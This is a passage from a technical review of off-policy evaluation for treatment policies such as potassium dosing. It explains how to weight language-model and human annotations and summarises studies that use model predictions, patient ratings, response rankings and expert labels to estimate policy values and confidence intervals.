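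The error formula above still gives the best weight for such a prediction. If the prediction has a fixed error $\varepsilon$ and no noise of its own, it should count as much as $(1-\pi_b)\,\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ real patients. For the dose with a behaviour probability of 0.2, a prediction that is off by 0.3 should count as much as 2.2 patients, and one off by 0.1 as much as 20. Filling in thousands of missing annotations from the model and treating each as a new observation would give the model's predictions far too much weight.

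Errors that are correlated across doses can be better or worse than independent ones. Suppose the model overrates both 20 and 40 mEq by 0.2. The direct-method part is 0.2 too high for every patient, and the correction subtracts 0.2 times the ratio, whichever dose the patient received. If the ratio is close to 1, these effects nearly cancel within each record. In the running example, this error adds 0.018 to the variance per record. If the model instead overrates 20 mEq and underrates 40 mEq by 0.2 each, the error adds 0.051.

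With preference scores, a wrong zero point for a patient causes the first kind of error, and a wrong unit causes the second. With DM+-IS, a mistake in the unit is therefore likely to distort the estimate more than a mistake of the same size in the zero point. Either mistake only makes the estimate less precise if the records cover every dose, but if nobody received 40 mEq, both go directly into the estimated value of the new rule.

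An anchored annotation contains the patient's own logged reward. If the hospital also uses that patient's record in the correction, the reward model is no longer independent of the correction data, and the proof that DM+-IS is unbiased doesn't apply. The hospital can avoid this by splitting its records in half. It would use one half to estimate the unit, compute the anchored annotations and fit the reward model, and the other half to calculate the estimate. It could then swap the halves and average the two results, so that every patient's reward contributes to the correction once.

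## What has been tried with human and machine judgements?

There seems to be no published study that fits a model to preferences and uses its predictions in C-IS or DM+-IS. Several studies do part of this. One uses language models to predict the results of untried doses, and others evaluate new policies from people's ratings, labels or votes about things that did happen.

### Language models that predict blood tests

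In *APRIL*, Mandyam and colleagues turned language models' predictions of blood levels into annotations, as described earlier. Each prompt contained the patient's chart, the untried dose and a paragraph on which features matter most from UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians. The researchers asked for the blood level three hours after the infusion ended. They did the same for sodium, with six possible doses of concentrated saline. They then fitted a linear regression to the real rewards and the annotations together and used it in the direct method.

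They could check the predictions only for doses that patients had received. They sorted the blood levels into categories, such as below, within and above the normal range, and calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's predictions that are right with the share of each category's cases that it finds. A perfect score is 1. Five models scored between 0.79 and 0.89 for potassium and between 0.74 and 0.81 for sodium. These scores are hard to judge without knowing how common each category was. If 85 per cent of patients ended up in range, predicting "in range" for everyone would score 0.78.

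For the main test, they used the records of one group of patients to estimate the average reward of another group's treatment.

| Records from | Treatment evaluated | Overlap in doses | Effect of annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men's | Nearly complete | Little or none, as the error was already near zero |
| Patients without kidney disease (potassium) or cirrhosis (sodium) | Patients with the disease | Partial | Usually a significant reduction in error |
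| Patients on low doses | Patients on high doses | Very little | Error down by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium |

The reductions are large partly because the baseline is weak. A linear regression fitted to low doses has to extrapolate to high ones, as in the earlier example where a straight line predicted a reward of 1.15 for 40 mEq. The "true" value also came from different patients, as in the *CANDOR* test, and patients on high doses presumably had lower potassium to begin with.

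The most accurate model did not produce the most useful annotations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best F1 scores for potassium in all three groups, but o1's annotations gave the lowest evaluation error. For sodium, o3-mini had the worst F1 scores of the five models, but its annotations were among the two most helpful sets. These rankings can differ because the F1 score counts mistakes about individual patients on doses they received, while the evaluation depends on the average error for doses they didn't receive, and mistakes in opposite directions cancel in an average.

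The improvement levelled off at about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. Averaging the potassium annotations of o1 and o3-mini gave worse results than o1 alone, and pooling them didn't help either. One would expect this if most of the remaining error was bias, which more annotations can't average out.

Mandyam and colleagues suggest using the entropy of the doses in the combined data to decide when to stop collecting annotations. The entropy is $-\sum_a p_a\ln p_a$, where $p_a$ is the share of dose $a$. If the records contain only 0 and 10 mEq, equally often, the entropy is 0.69. Adding annotations for 20 and 40 mEq until all four doses are equally common raises it to 1.39, the maximum for four doses. The entropy shows whether every dose is well represented, but not whether the annotations are correct.

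The other two models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5. Newer models have since replaced all five and may well predict blood levels better. Given the results for o3-mini, someone would still have to test whether better predictions make the evaluation more accurate.

### Ratings at the end of treatment

A patient with Parkinson's disease can say how well ten minutes of electrical brain stimulation went, but not which of the 300 adjustments to the current helped. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, estimate how people would rate a new policy when the records contain only one rating per session. (This is a different group from the one that studied over-optimisation.)

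The simplest approach is to treat the rating as a reward at the last step. Importance sampling then multiplies the ratios of all the steps. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, the rating of a 12-step session counts 130 times. A reward at the third step would count only 3.4 times. They therefore divide each rating among the steps before evaluating the policy:

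1. A neural network learns to compress each step, with its history, into a short list of numbers. From these numbers it has to reproduce the patient's state, the program's ordinary reward and, at the end, the rating.
2. A second network assigns a human reward to each step, so that the discounted rewards in a session add up to its rating.
3. Many divisions would satisfy this, so training also pulls the reward for each step towards $(1-\gamma)G$, where $G$ is the rating of another session that contains a similar step. This is the constant reward that would add up to $G$ over a very long session.
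4. Any standard estimator can then use the reconstructed rewards.

The third step resembles the method of Bewley and colleagues, who split each trajectory's score evenly and averaged over steps of the same type.

The first test involved four patients. Half of each session's score was the patient's satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10, and the rest came from hand-grasp speed and tremor. For each patient, the researchers estimated the scores of six policies and compared the estimates with the results of more than 100 minutes of clinical testing. Reconstructing the rewards reduced the error and improved the policy rankings with all four estimators they tried.

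The test also showed why the program's own reward couldn't replace the patients' scores. Across policies, the two were negatively correlated for every patient, from −0.28 to −0.60. Gao and colleagues attribute the negative sign to the program's reward consisting only of penalties, but subtracting a constant from a reward doesn't change its correlations. The policies that the program's reward favoured seem to have received somewhat lower scores from patients, though six policies per patient is a very small sample.

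The second test was on a tutoring program in a university statistics course. For each of 12 problems, the program had the student work alone, gave hints or showed the solution. The "human" score was the student's improvement between two exams, which is an outcome rather than an opinion. The test used records of 1,148 students from four years to evaluate four policies that another 140 students used in the fifth year. In the table, DICE is a method that estimates how often the new policy would reach each state and action, and fitted Q-evaluation is a multi-step direct method.

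| Estimator | Error, score at last step | Error, reconstructed | Rank correlation, score at last step | Rank correlation, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Doubly robust | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| DICE | 2.33 | 1.01 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The estimates improved throughout, but they were no better for picking the single best policy, except slightly with DICE. The true values are also rough, since each is based on about 35 students.

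Gao and colleagues chose ratings over rankings because a patient can't undergo the same operation several times and rank the experiences. Their method spreads a known score over the steps that led to it. It adds no information about actions the old policies never took.

### Rankings of another model's responses

Rankings of texts are easier to collect, because a judge can read several answers to the same prompt. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) ask in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* whether rankings of one language model's responses can be used to evaluate another model. In their setup, a model lists $K$ responses to each prompt and a person reorders them. A model's value is the probability that the first response it lists is the person's favourite.

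This avoids having to find a unit, because a probability already has a scale. The scores of an ordinary reward model don't, which is essentially why the researchers left them out of their comparison of absolute errors. But the measure compares a model only with itself, so a model that always lists two equally excellent responses gets the same value, 0.5, as one that always lists two equally bad ones.

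Ordinary importance sampling reweights each record by how likely the new model is to produce the same list in the same order. Bhargava and colleagues assume that a person's favourite depends only on which responses are in the list, so the order doesn't matter. Their improved estimator is

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\nu_e(S_i)}{\nu_b(S_i)}\;q_e(a_i^*\mid S_i),$$

where $\nu_e(S)$ and $\nu_b(S)$ are the probabilities that the new and old models list the set of responses $S$ in any order, $a^*$ is the favourite and $q_e(a^*\mid S)$ is the probability that the new model would list it first.

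Suppose the old model gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new one with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. One record contains A and B, and the person preferred B. The new model is 0.31 times as likely as the old one to list this pair and would put B first 53 per cent of the time, so the record contributes 0.17 to the estimate. Ordinary importance sampling would contribute 0.40 if the old model listed B first and 0 otherwise, which gives the same average but a noisier estimate.

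The published formula has a small flaw. It calculates $q_e$ by dividing the new model's probability for B by its total probability for A and B, which gives 0.6 here instead of 0.53. The two values match only if each list contains every possible response. With shorter lists, the estimator is somewhat biased, although the paper presents a proof that it is unbiased.

For a realistic test, Bhargava and colleagues took 500 prompts with seven responses each from the public dataset Nectar. They treated Microsoft's Phi-3 as the old model and mixtures of Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3 as the new ones. The improved estimator had the lowest error on lists of more than two responses, and ordinary importance sampling had the highest error at every list length. On lists of two, the direct method did well because the best two responses were usually almost tied, so a constant guess of 0.5 was nearly right.

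This is a better test of the reweighting than of human judgement. The researchers only calculated how likely each model was to give the responses, which neither model wrote. The dataset also comes from a project on AI feedback, so a language model probably ranked the responses.

### A few expert labels and many machine ones

Some records contain the outcome only in text, so someone has to read them to find it. For *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026) worked with a nonprofit that visits homeless people on the street and writes a note after each visit. A language model can label all the notes cheaply but may be biased, and experts can label only some.

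Their estimator starts with machine labels and corrects them with expert ones. With one decision per client, each client contributes

$$\hat v=\hat v_{\text{DR}}(b)+\frac{C}{\Lambda}\,\rho\,(R-b).$$

Here $b$ is the reward predicted from the text, $R$ is the expert's label, and $\hat v_{\text{DR}}(b)$ is the doubly robust estimate with $b$ in place of the reward. $C$ is 1 if an expert labels this client's notes and 0 otherwise, $\Lambda$ is the probability that $C = 1$, and $\rho$ is the importance-sampling ratio.

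Suppose the predictions are always 0.1 too low and experts label a random quarter of the clients. Each labelled client counts four times, so when $\rho$ is 1 the correction averages 0.25 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.1, which removes the bias. Because the researchers choose the labelling probabilities, this works however bad the predictions are, although worse predictions make the estimate less precise.

DM+-IS follows the same principle, using real data to correct a prediction that may be wrong. But the experts here label what happened, not what would have happened if the outreach workers had visited more often.

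#### Choosing what to label

The labelling plan affects the variance per client only through the term $\mathbb E[\rho^2s^2/\Lambda]$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the expert's label given everything already known. For a fixed number of labels, this term is smallest when $\Lambda$ is proportional to $\rho s$. The best plan therefore concentrates expert labels on clients whose outcome is hard to predict and whose treatment is common under the new policy.

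Suppose $\rho s$ is 0.4 for half the clients and 0.1 for the other half, and the budget covers half of all clients. The best plan is to label 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, which makes this term 0.125. Random labelling makes it 0.17.

The researchers usually estimate $s$ from a first batch that they label at random. If the outcome is yes or no, $s=\sqrt{b(1-b)}$, so a label is most valuable when the prediction is near 0.5. When a client has several periods, an expert labels a later period only after the earlier ones, and the rule applies to each period. Chae and colleagues also tried a rule based on uncertainty alone, without $\rho$, and it achieved little of the improvement.

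#### The homelessness notes

The main dataset contained about 40,000 notes on 775 clients over two years. Social work students labelled a sample on a scale from no progress to a new home. The researchers compared these labels with those of Gemma 3 12B, an open language model from Google, before and after training it on expert labels. The table shows the percentage of notes at each level.

| Level of progress | Experts | Gemma, untuned | Gemma, fine-tuned |
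|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 50.7 | 43.1 |
| Conversation | 43.1 | 41.3 | 41.6 |
| Plans and paperwork | 8.2 | 6.9 | 10.6 |
| Milestones | 4.6 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

The untuned model found less than a quarter as many milestones (such as completed appointments) as the experts did. The researchers suspect that the notes reflect the organisation's own ways of assessing progress, which a general language model hasn't seen. Hospital notes could easily cause the same problem.

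The new policy moved each client to the next higher fifth in the ranking by number of contacts, for example from 11–21 contacts in six months to 22–52. With all the labels, the estimated share of clients whose housing improved rose from 22.5 per cent to 27.9 per cent (95 per cent interval 23.0 to 32.8 for the second figure).

Chae and colleagues then hid some of the labels and compared their labelling plan with random labelling. When experts labelled at least half the data, the plan reduced the error by 37 to 65 per cent for housing and by 21 to 67 per cent for progress towards a housing application. At moderate budgets, the plan needed roughly a quarter to a third fewer labels to get an interval of the same width.

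"Error" here means the distance from the estimate made with all the labels, because nobody knows the policy's true value. If outreach workers visited people more often when those people were close to getting a home, both estimates would be too high, and this measure wouldn't reveal that bias. In a simulator fitted to the same clients, where the true value was known, the error still fell by 12 to 38 per cent for housing and 37 to 60 per cent for progress.

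#### Votes on chatbots

The second dataset came from LMArena, a website where users see answers from two language models and vote for one, a tie or "both bad". The action was the type of pair shown, which could be two closed models, two open-weight models or one of each. The reward was 1 unless the user voted "both bad". The new policy showed all three types equally often.

With all the votes, the estimated reward was 0.967 under the website's own policy and 0.958 under the new one. The labelling plan reduced the error by 55 to 62 per cent at every budget, compared with random labelling. With 30 per cent of the votes, the typical error was 0.0086 with random labelling, almost as large as the difference between the policies, and 0.0033 with the plan. For a milder policy that only tilted towards open-weight models, the error fell by 7 to 21 per cent. The plan helps less there because the ratios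 are closer to 1, so $\rho$ gives less reason to favour some sessions over others.

This experiment comes closest to using a preference model inside offline evaluation. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to real votes, using text features and scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, the dedicated reward model in the earlier benchmark table, to predict the probability that a user finds at least one answer acceptable. The regression gives the scores a zero point and a unit, much as anchoring would for potassium. But users voted only on pairs of answers they had seen.

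*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that treating a language model's scores as rewards can reverse the ranking of policies. It proposes calibrating the scores on a small set of trusted labels. Because a calibration that works for one policy can fail for another, it then checks separately for each new policy whether the average remaining error is still zero. A hospital could run this check only on doses that some patients received.

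### Confidence intervals with artificial data

A hospital also needs to know how far off its estimate might be. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, calculate confidence intervals from real records combined with artificial ones. They train a generative model on the records and use it to simulate whole courses of treatment under the new policy. Their main estimator, DR-PPI, is

$$\hat V=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\tilde J_j}_{\text{simulated courses}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\rho_iJ_i-\bar J_i\big)}_{\text{correction}},$$

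where $\tilde J_j$ is the return of a simulated course, $J_i$ is the return of a real one, $\rho_i$ is the product of its ratios and $\bar J_i$ is the average return of simulated courses with the same starting state. They use separate halves of the records for the generative model and the correction, with the same swap as in the previous section. The spread of the terms gives the interval.

Without the correction, the intervals can be dangerously narrow. The table gives the widths of nominal 95 per cent intervals in the sepsis simulator and for potassium patients at the Boston hospital.

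| Method | Sepsis (true value −0.56) | Potassium (true value 0.746) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, bootstrap interval | 1.48 | 1.09 |
| Artificial courses added as if real | 0.007, misses the true value | 0.007, misses the true value |
| DR-PPI | 1.19 | 1.19 |

Adding thousands of artificial courses narrows the interval as if they were thousands of patients, but it doesn't reduce the error they share. Adding more of an annotation model's predictions doesn't reduce their shared error either. Over repeated runs, DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value 96 to 98 per cent of the time.

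For potassium, though, the artificial data didn't help. The interval was slightly wider than the one from importance sampling, and its width exceeded the value it was meant to estimate. Mandyam and colleagues attribute this to a poor generative model. The records also came from patients on less than 20 mEq, while the policy came from patients on 20 or more, which seems to break the support condition required for the guarantee.

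A second method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for patients who begin in one particular state. It measures how far real and simulated returns differ, gives more weight to courses that fit the new policy, and adds the resulting range to the simulated average. For potassium, its intervals averaged only 0.21 in width and contained the true value in 94 per cent of runs. Coverage fell to 92 per cent in two of the other tests. The theory allows for some shortfall because the method has to pool patients whose starting states are similar but not identical.

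### Can people judge what didn't happen?

The patients rated stimulation they had received, the social work students read about visits that took place, and the LMArena users voted on answers they were shown. None of these studies had a person judge the result of an action nobody took, so they provide no evidence on how accurate clinicians' counterfactual annotations would be.

Unobserved alternatives are hardly a problem for language models, because a researcher can generate an answer that the model didn't give and have someone judge the actual text. A clinician can't see the blood test that would have followed a 40 mEq dose that wasn't given, and has to forecast it. Good results with votes on chatbots are therefore weak evidence that comparisons of doses would work.

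A hospital could test its clinicians the way *APRIL* tested language models, by asking them to predict the hidden result of a dose that a patient received. If the gap between prediction and result has a standard deviation of 0.3, 200 patients per dose would measure the average bias to within about 0.04. That is precise enough for most of the previous section's limits on tolerable bias, which ranged from 0.04 to 0.46. The test would probably overstate the clinicians' accuracy, because colleagues chose each dose to suit the patient. A trial that assigned doses at random would remove this advantage.

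The same trial could test comparisons. Without seeing any results, clinicians would say which of two doses should bring each patient closer to the normal range. The hospital could then check whether the doses they preferred had higher average rewards, and whether one value of $\beta$ fitted every pair. It could also hide all the results for one dose, predict them from the comparisons, and measure the error.

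Pace and colleagues asked for similar judgements about simulated courses of treatment, but a program supplied the answers and the aim was to learn a policy.
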